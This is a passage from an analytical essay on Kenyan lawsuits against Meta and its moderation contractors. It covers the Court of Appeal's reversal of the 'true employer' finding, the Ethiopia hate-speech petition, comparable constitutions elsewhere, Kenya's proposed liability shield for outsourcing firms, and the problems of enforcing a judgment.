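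Mutemi tried to save the ruling by arguing that these findings were only observations, which the companies could not appeal because they did not appear in the formal orders. This defence was awkward because Martha Dark, a director of Foxglove, the British group supporting the moderators, had called the June decision their most important ruling, according to Bizcommunity's *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court*. The appeal judges accepted Mutemi's point about the affidavits Ongaya had struck out, but not about his findings on employment and illness, which they said could prejudice a fair trial.

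The companies also objected to the orders. Before trial, a court needs an unusually strong case to order someone to act rather than refrain from acting, and the companies did not think Ongaya had applied that standard. In extending the contracts, Ongaya assumed that they were valid and that Meta was a party to the employment, both of which the companies disputed. In ordering psychiatric care, Ongaya assumed that the moderators were ill because of their work.

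In one criticism, the judges wrongly said that Ongaya had told the companies to review Kenya's law on digital work. He had given that task to five of the interested parties. The mistake does not weaken the judges' main point.

Mutemi argued more broadly that Article 23 lets a court devise whatever remedy justice requires. The judges called this "attractive" but said that the article is "not an open licence". A court must still follow its procedures and be fair to both sides, and Article 50 gives companies as well as workers the right to a fair trial. Under Article 23, a court can extend a temporary order, as the jurisdiction judgment allowed, but it cannot grant the petitioners what they are suing for before the trial.

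The moderators had good reason to want protection. The Katiba Institute, which supported them, argued that without the orders the authorities might deport some of them before the case ended. But the orders also affected people outside the dispute. Business Daily's *Court dismisses contempt charges against Facebook owner Mark Zuckerberg* reported Majorel's claim that 230 of its own recruits were sitting idle. Majorel later told the appeal judges that it had dismissed more than 200 staff in December 2023. Ongaya could have made a narrower ruling that was easier to defend, by finding it arguable that Meta was an employer and pausing the redundancies without deciding the point.

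The Court of Appeal left Mutemi's theory open, saying that the identity of the employer, the lawfulness of the redundancies and the alleged violations were all matters for a full hearing. The moderators lost their temporary protection but can still pursue their claims. Nobody can now rely on the June 2023 ruling as a finding that Meta employed them.

Accounts of the litigation often omit that the court overturned the finding that Meta was the "true employer". Nothias, for example, reports the finding and describes September 2024 as a significant blow to Meta in both labour cases, without mentioning the reversal on the same day. A reader would conclude that Mutemi had won the argument about outsourcing, when she still has to prove it.

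### What would prove that Meta was in control?

Companies often buy services from one another without employing each other's staff. A bank that hires a cleaning firm can say which floors it wants cleaned and refuse to pay for bad work. It does not usually time each cleaner or set their pay.

By that comparison, the facts Sama admits help the moderators less than Ongaya thought. Nobody could moderate Facebook without Meta's rules on what may stay up, so those rules partly describe the service Meta was buying. The same is true of the software, since the posts were on Meta's systems. The moderators would have stronger evidence if they could prove that Meta set the time allowed for each item, scored individual moderators, counted their breaks and adjusted their pay to match. Sama disputes much of this. Gebrekidan's offer letter promised a fixed 60,000 shillings a month before deductions, which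 suggests that any scores affected bonuses rather than basic salary.

The missing contracts could settle several of these points:

- **Payment.** A price for each item reviewed would look like the purchase of a service. Money calculated for each moderator, with individual bonuses, would look more like a payroll.
- **Staffing.** Yilma swore that Meta controlled how many moderators Sama engaged, what they earned and what psychological support they received. The contracts may show whether it had those powers, and whether it could have a particular person removed.
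- **The end of the work.** The terms on renewal, read with the companies' letters, could show whether Meta or Sama brought the arrangement to an end.

A clause naming Sama as the sole employer would help Meta, but it should not be decisive. The moderators did not sign these contracts, and if such a clause were decisive, a company could avoid an employer's duties by writing that it had none.

The best comparison in Kenyan law is *Opige v Bollore Africa Logistics* (2022), which Ongaya distinguished because the outsourcing agreement in that case was in evidence. The agreement required a new contractor to take over the previous contractor's workers on their existing terms. The labour court still held that the contractor was their sole employer, partly because the workers' own witness had said so. This hurts Mutemi's case because it suggests that a customer can influence whom its contractor hires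 without becoming the employer. The agreement does help her clients in one respect, by showing that Meta could have asked Majorel to keep them on, so they did not have to lose their jobs when Meta changed contractors.

Mutemi's theory is more persuasive if each company answers for what it controlled. Meta would be responsible for the flow of graphic material and any time limits it imposed, and Sama for recruitment, work permits and the counsellors it hired. Ongaya went much further, placing all of an employer's legal duties on Meta unless Meta could show that a contract had divided them. If that were the law, any business whose software directs a contractor's staff might have to justify the contractor's redundancies. A judge reluctant to go that far could still hold Meta liable for psychological harm but reject the claim that it dismissed anyone.

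### The labour cases since 2023

The parties tried to settle while Ongaya's orders were still in force. In August 2023 they agreed to try to reach a deal within 21 days through mediation led by Kenya's former Chief Justice, Willy Mutunga. The mediation had failed by October. Mutemi told the labour court that there had been "no genuine effort from the respondents" (John Muthoni, 2023, *Ex-Facebook staff to sue Samasource, Meta for contempt*). *Facebook parent Meta not in contempt* (Deutsche Welle, 2023) reported that the moderators had turned down an offer as too low. Both accounts may be true, since the companies could have made an offer that the moderators did not think was serious.

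Mutemi then asked the court to punish the companies for contempt, because many of her clients were no longer receiving wages despite the orders. Sama said it was paying those whose contracts were still running and that the others' contracts had lapsed. Nduma refused on 7 December 2023, finding that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" disobeyed the orders and that the companies had done what they thought was lawful (Reuters, *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court*, 2023). He gave Mutemi 45 days to amend the application and promised to give the case priority if the parties did not settle.

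More than two years later, the trial had still not taken place. Nduma was due to rule in both labour petitions on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed the rulings without a new date. The petitioners said they might ask the Chief Justice to intervene, according to Capital FM. The cross-examination of the Meta director Laura O'Hanlon, which the court had ordered by that April, should bear directly on the question of control. In November, Ngugi still described the litigation as a test of whether Meta could step back from responsibility for the workers' welfare.

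In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing more work from Meta, which it said it had tried to keep, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). In August, Kamau Muthoni reported a new case in which 30 former workers were claiming 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama, although the reported 100 million shillings each would total 3 billion. Lawrence Kiptanui represents them, while Mutemi's firm represents the 185 moderators in the older case. The report's headline calls the new claimants moderators, but much of the work they describe was labelling images and sound to train AI, including recordings from Meta's smart glasses. They also want the court to strike down the confidentiality agreements they signed.

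## Can litigants in other countries use the same approach?

Mutemi believes the Kenyan cases could change how technology companies are held responsible worldwide. In CIVICUS Lens' June 2025 interview, *The Algorithm Increases Harmful Content's Reach*, she contrasted Kenya with countries that give platforms a broad "safe harbour", meaning protection from claims over what their users post. She said Kenyan courts had relied on constitutional rights "to pierce that immunity". She added that the labour cases could set global standards for the treatment of remote workers and clarify who is responsible in a long supply chain, though she did not call the litigation a model for others.

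Kenyan courts have let the claims against Meta continue, but they have not decided whether a platform is immune from liability for users' posts. Mutemi described the labour petitions as the first to hold a major technology company accountable for labour abuses outside the United States, but no court has yet found Meta liable in them.

In its introduction to the interview, CIVICUS attributes the hope of a "global precedent" to digital rights groups. A Kenyan judgment would not bind courts in other countries, though at most their judges might find its reasoning persuasive. Foxglove, which also supports the moderators, calls the Ethiopia petition its own in *Court says our case challenging Facebook's algorithm spreading death and hate speech* (2025).

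### From workers to users

The Ethiopia petition extends Mutemi's theory to people who never worked for Meta or its contractors. According to Meareg and Tekle's *Petition* (2022), a Facebook page with 50,000 followers posted a photograph of Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, on 9 October 2021 and accused him of abuses. A second post named his neighbourhood the next day. Meareg reported the first post on 14 October. Gunmen killed his father outside the family home on 3 November. Eight days later, Meta told Meareg that it had removed the post, but he found it still online, and it was still there when his lawyers prepared the petition in December 2022.

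Fisseha Tekle's claim is different because he was living in Kenya when the posts about him appeared. He had investigated abuses in Ethiopia for Amnesty International and says more than thirty hateful posts targeted him between May 2020 and February 2021. He no longer felt able to visit his family in Ethiopia.

The petition gives four grounds for a Kenyan court to hear both claims:

- **Recommendations.** Facebook's algorithm chooses what users in Kenya see, including the posts about Tekle. The petitioners treat this as Meta acting in Kenya.
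- **Moderation.** Nairobi was the centre for reviewing posts from most of eastern and southern Africa, so decisions to remove posts or leave them up took place there.
- **Advertising.** Meta sells access to Kenyan users and pays tax in Kenya on that business.
- **Dignity.** Article 19(2) says that the purpose of protecting rights is to preserve the dignity of individuals and communities, which the petitioners say obliges the court to prevent further harm.

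Lawyers elsewhere could most easily copy the argument about recommendations, since Facebook has users almost everywhere. The moderation argument applies only in a country where the reviewers work, but there it could help victims who live abroad, such as Meareg. Advertising shows that Meta does business in a country, but not that it violated anyone's rights there. The appeal to dignity does not define the limits of a court's power, so it adds little to the other grounds.

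Meareg's claim also has a gap in its evidence. The petition says there is "no doubt" that his report reached a moderator in Nairobi, but also that Meta used automated review and hired too few people. If nobody opened the report before the killing, the cause may have been a staffing decision made outside Kenya. Meta's records of who reviewed the post, and when, would matter more than general evidence about the Nairobi office.

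The petitioners connect this claim to the moderators' working conditions, saying that moderators had seconds to judge each post and covered only three of Ethiopia's 85 languages. They want a declaration that Meta violated users' rights by failing to staff and support moderators properly, so evidence that the job was unmanageable could help both workers and users.

The petitioners plead rights to life, dignity, privacy and equality, among others. The consumer rights in Article 46 apply fairly naturally to a private company because they concern the quality and safety of goods and services. Article 33(2) is less helpful because it excludes hate speech and incitement from freedom of expression but does not require a platform to remove them.

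The petitioners seek very large remedies. As an alternative to a separate hearing on damages, they propose a fund of 250 billion shillings for victims and another of 50 billion for users shown sponsored hateful posts. They also want Meta to stop recommending hateful content within 14 days and to train its systems within 60 days in every local language of the countries served from Nairobi. They point out that Meta used emergency restrictions after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which helps to show that safeguards were possible. But a Kenyan judge would still have to supervise changes affecting a region of about 500 million people.

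### Meta's terms of service and the 2025 ruling

Meta asked the High Court to strike out the petition because the events took place in Ethiopia and the company had no employees or infrastructure in Kenya. It also said that its contractor had stopped moderating in March 2023 and that a court could not enforce the orders about its algorithm in Kenya. In the High Court of Kenya's *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Meta also argued that the case was really about Facebook's terms of service, which send disputes to courts in California, so the judge should avoid the constitutional questions. Litigants in many other countries would face the same objection.

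The petitioners replied that they were not suing for breach of the terms and that contract law could not provide the remedies they wanted. Amnesty International, which had joined the case, cited the Kenyan Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Bia Tosha* that courts cannot ignore alleged constitutional violations merely because the parties had a contract. There is a further answer in the case of Meareg's father, who, according to the petition, never had a social media account and so had not agreed to Facebook's terms.

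On 3 April 2025, Justice Mugambi refused to strike out the petition. He held that the High Court could consider whether acts or omissions by moderators in Kenya had affected human rights in other countries. This is useful to victims outside Kenya. But he gave little reasoning on the California clause and rejected in one sentence the argument for avoiding constitutional questions, so lawyers elsewhere have little to cite against the same terms.

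He also sent the case to the Chief Justice to appoint at least three judges to hear it. The Katiba Institute's summary of the ruling lists the questions he certified: how far platforms should answer for violations involving AI, whether Meta's systems discriminate between regions, and whether the court has jurisdiction over digital decisions whose effects cross borders. The last question overlaps with his ruling, so the larger bench may reconsider jurisdiction.

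After the ruling, Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International. The petitioners later applied to add new evidence, and Gathimba reported that the High Court would hear Meta's objections on 12 November 2026. That dispute concerned what evidence the court would consider, not whether Meta was liable.

The ruling also did not depend on Meta having employed the moderators. In 2023 the petitioners told the High Court that the labour court had "conclusively held" that Meta was the moderators' employer. The Court of Appeal overturned that finding in 2024, but Mugambi still let the petition proceed. Users elsewhere could therefore rely on moderation in their country without first proving who employed the moderators.

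### Which constitutions would allow it?

The most important requirement is a constitution that binds companies. Claimants also need rules that let them sue on behalf of others, a connection to the country through work done or harm suffered there, and lawyers who can stay on a case for years. Foxglove supported the Ethiopia petition, and seven organisations, including Kenya's bar association, joined it as interested parties. A worker who has lost a job that paid 60,000 shillings a month could not finance such a case alone.

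South Africa comes close to Kenya on the first requirement. Under section 8(2) of its Constitution, a right binds a private person or company "if, and to the extent that, it is applicable", given the nature of the right and of the duty it would impose. A South African judge must therefore decide whether each right suits a company, whereas under Kenya's Article 20(1) the Bill of Rights binds everyone by default. South Africa also lets people sue on behalf of a class or in the public interest.

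South Africa's labour law presents a greater obstacle. The Constitution guarantees fair labour practices, but in a 2007 case brought by a soldiers' union, the Constitutional Court held that litigants must normally use the statute passed to give effect to a right. Moderators in Johannesburg would probably have to begin with the Labour Relations Act. The Act could still help them, because it treats many lower-paid workers as employees of the client if a labour broker has supplied them for more than three months. Meta would answer that its contractor sells a moderation service rather than just supplying staff.

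Ghana's Article 12(1) requires "all natural and legal persons in Ghana" to respect constitutional rights where those rights apply to them. If Meta had no office there, it could readily argue that it is not "in Ghana", so claimants would need to show that a digital business can be present without one. Ghana's Constitution also guarantees safe and healthy working conditions, which suits a moderator's claim well. But Article 33, under which people enforce their rights in the High Court, refers to a violation "in relation to" the person suing, which makes a broad class claim harder than in Kenya.

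The US Constitution mainly restrains government. Its ban on slavery also covers private conduct, but a moderator could not use the Constitution to sue Meta over low pay or poor counselling. Moderators can still use ordinary law against a company that outsources the work. Selena Scola, who moderated Facebook posts for a contractor in California, sued Facebook in 2018, alleging that it had failed to protect moderators from psychological harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by more than 10,000 current and former moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. Where a country's negligence or workplace safety law covers companies that outsource work, litigants may not need Mutemi's constitutional theory.

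### Have others followed?

Ghana offers the clearest connection. In April 2025 the Guardian reported that Foxglove and a Ghanaian law firm, Agency Seven Seven, were preparing claims for moderators at a Majorel site in Accra, one over psychological harm and another over an unfair dismissal. Foxglove and Majorel both link these claims to the Kenyan litigation, but that doesn't show that the Ghanaian lawyers planned to rely on Article 12(1), since they could sue for negligence or under employment law.

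A Nigerian case has gone further than the Kenyan ones by producing a judgment against Meta. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a Lagos judge ruled in 2026 that a contract with users was not a legal basis for profiling them on Facebook and Instagram. The judge gave Meta eight weeks to comply. The case was a privacy claim about advertising, and its success is not evidence that the claimants borrowed from Mutemi, but it shows that users can challenge Meta in an African court without first resolving who employs its moderators.

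### Kenya's attempt to protect outsourcing

The Kenyan government worries that these lawsuits will drive work away. In November 2024, soon after Meta lost its jurisdiction appeal, Senate majority leader Aaron Cheruiyot introduced the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill. Mutura (2025) reported in *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* that Clause 10 of the bill would make local outsourcing firms solely liable for claims by technology workers. Cheruiyot argued that Kenya had to change its law to compete for technology jobs.

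President William Ruto said that Sama had asked him for protection and had planned to move to Uganda. He told a meeting in Nairobi that "we have changed the law, so nobody will take you to court again", but the law had not changed. In September 2025 the bill had passed the Senate but had not yet gone to the National Assembly.

Clause 10 would make the contractor solely liable. This would protect Meta and leave Sama to pay, so the clause would not do what Ruto promised Sama. Sama might gain indirectly if foreign customers became more willing to hire it, but its own legal risk would increase.

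Thirty-five technology workers, supported by the Oversight Lab, which Mutemi directs, asked the High Court to stop the bill. They say the Senate refused to hear them and let technology companies shape the legislation. They want the court to declare the Senate's process unconstitutional and bar the National Assembly from considering the bill. Winning on the lack of consultation might only delay the bill, since senators could consult the public and pass it again.

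The government's concern about jobs is reasonable. Meta can move a contract quickly, and much of the harm falls on the workers in Nairobi. But protecting Meta from claims would not require it to stay, and Clause 10 would remove one of its reasons to check how contractors treat people. By November 2026, Gathimba was arguing that the government, in pursuing outsourcing work, had effectively taken Meta's side.

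If Parliament passed Clause 10, it could probably change claims that exist only under the Employment Act, such as compensation for unfair redundancy. Parliament would have more difficulty changing claims under the Bill of Rights, because Article 2(4) voids any law to the extent that it conflicts with the Constitution, and Article 24 allows Parliament to limit most rights only if the limit is reasonable and justifiable. Parliament cannot limit the Article 25 freedoms that Motaung pleads. Removing rights from the Constitution would require a referendum.

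The government could argue that Clause 10 only decides who must pay when someone violates a right, and leaves the right itself intact. That argument would be much stronger if the bill also required contractors to carry enough insurance to compensate every injured worker. Without that insurance, a worker could win against a contractor with no money while the company that caused the harm paid nothing. A court could reasonably find that this leaves the worker without an effective remedy. Clause 10, as Mutura describes it, covers only workers' claims, so it would not stop the Ethiopia petition.

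Mutemi's approach relies on constitutional rights, which are harder for a government to remove than statutory ones. If workers depend on a statute to bring claims against the company that outsources their work, a government that wants outsourcing jobs can amend it. However, a hostile government can still make a constitutional right slow and expensive to enforce.

### Moving the work and enforcing a judgment

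A contractor's departure from Kenya does not end claims over past violations. The petitioners in the Ethiopia case complain about decisions made while moderators still worked in Nairobi, so their claim continued after that work ended in 2023. Moving the work does weaken later claims by foreign users, who could no longer point to moderation in Kenya. New workers would have to sue in the country where the work had moved.

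Moving moderation work to the destinations mentioned so far would not necessarily free Meta from constitutional duties. Article 20(2) of Uganda's constitution requires "all persons" to respect rights, and Article 50 lets people and organisations sue over violations of someone else's rights. Ghana's constitution is also favourable, though it has a narrower rule on who may sue. A company could choose a country with weaker rights, but it would still need moderators who know the relevant languages and local politics. The larger risk may be that each move forces workers to find new lawyers and restart their legal challenge.

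A judgment against Meta might also be hard to collect. Most of its assets are outside Kenya, and the United States has no treaty requiring its courts to recognise Kenyan judgments. California has a statute for recognising final foreign awards of money, which would probably help moderators who won compensation for psychological injury. The statute does not cover fines or orders to change an algorithm. It also lets a judge refuse recognition if the foreign lawsuit broke an agreement to settle the dispute elsewhere, so Meta could cite its terms of service again.

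The Ethiopia petitioners may also have difficulty enforcing a judgment in the United States. The SPEECH Act, a US law of 2010, restricts the recognition of foreign defamation judgments, and it defines defamation broadly enough to include some claims that false speech caused emotional distress. Parts of Tekle's claim might fall within that definition, in which case an American court would consider whether the judgment was consistent with the First Amendment and with Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from many claims over users' posts. The immunity that Mutemi says Kenyan courts have pierced could therefore still protect the company when her client tries to collect.

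Claimants who win could try to avoid American courts by collecting in Kenya. Facebook has about 17 million users there, and Kenyan businesses pay Meta for advertising. If those businesses owed Meta money, a Kenyan court might order them to pay it to the claimants instead. That could cover a modest award, but it is unlikely to raise 300 billion shillings. To enforce an order changing Facebook's algorithm, the court would need Meta's cooperation or penalties in Kenya large enough to make compliance worthwhile.
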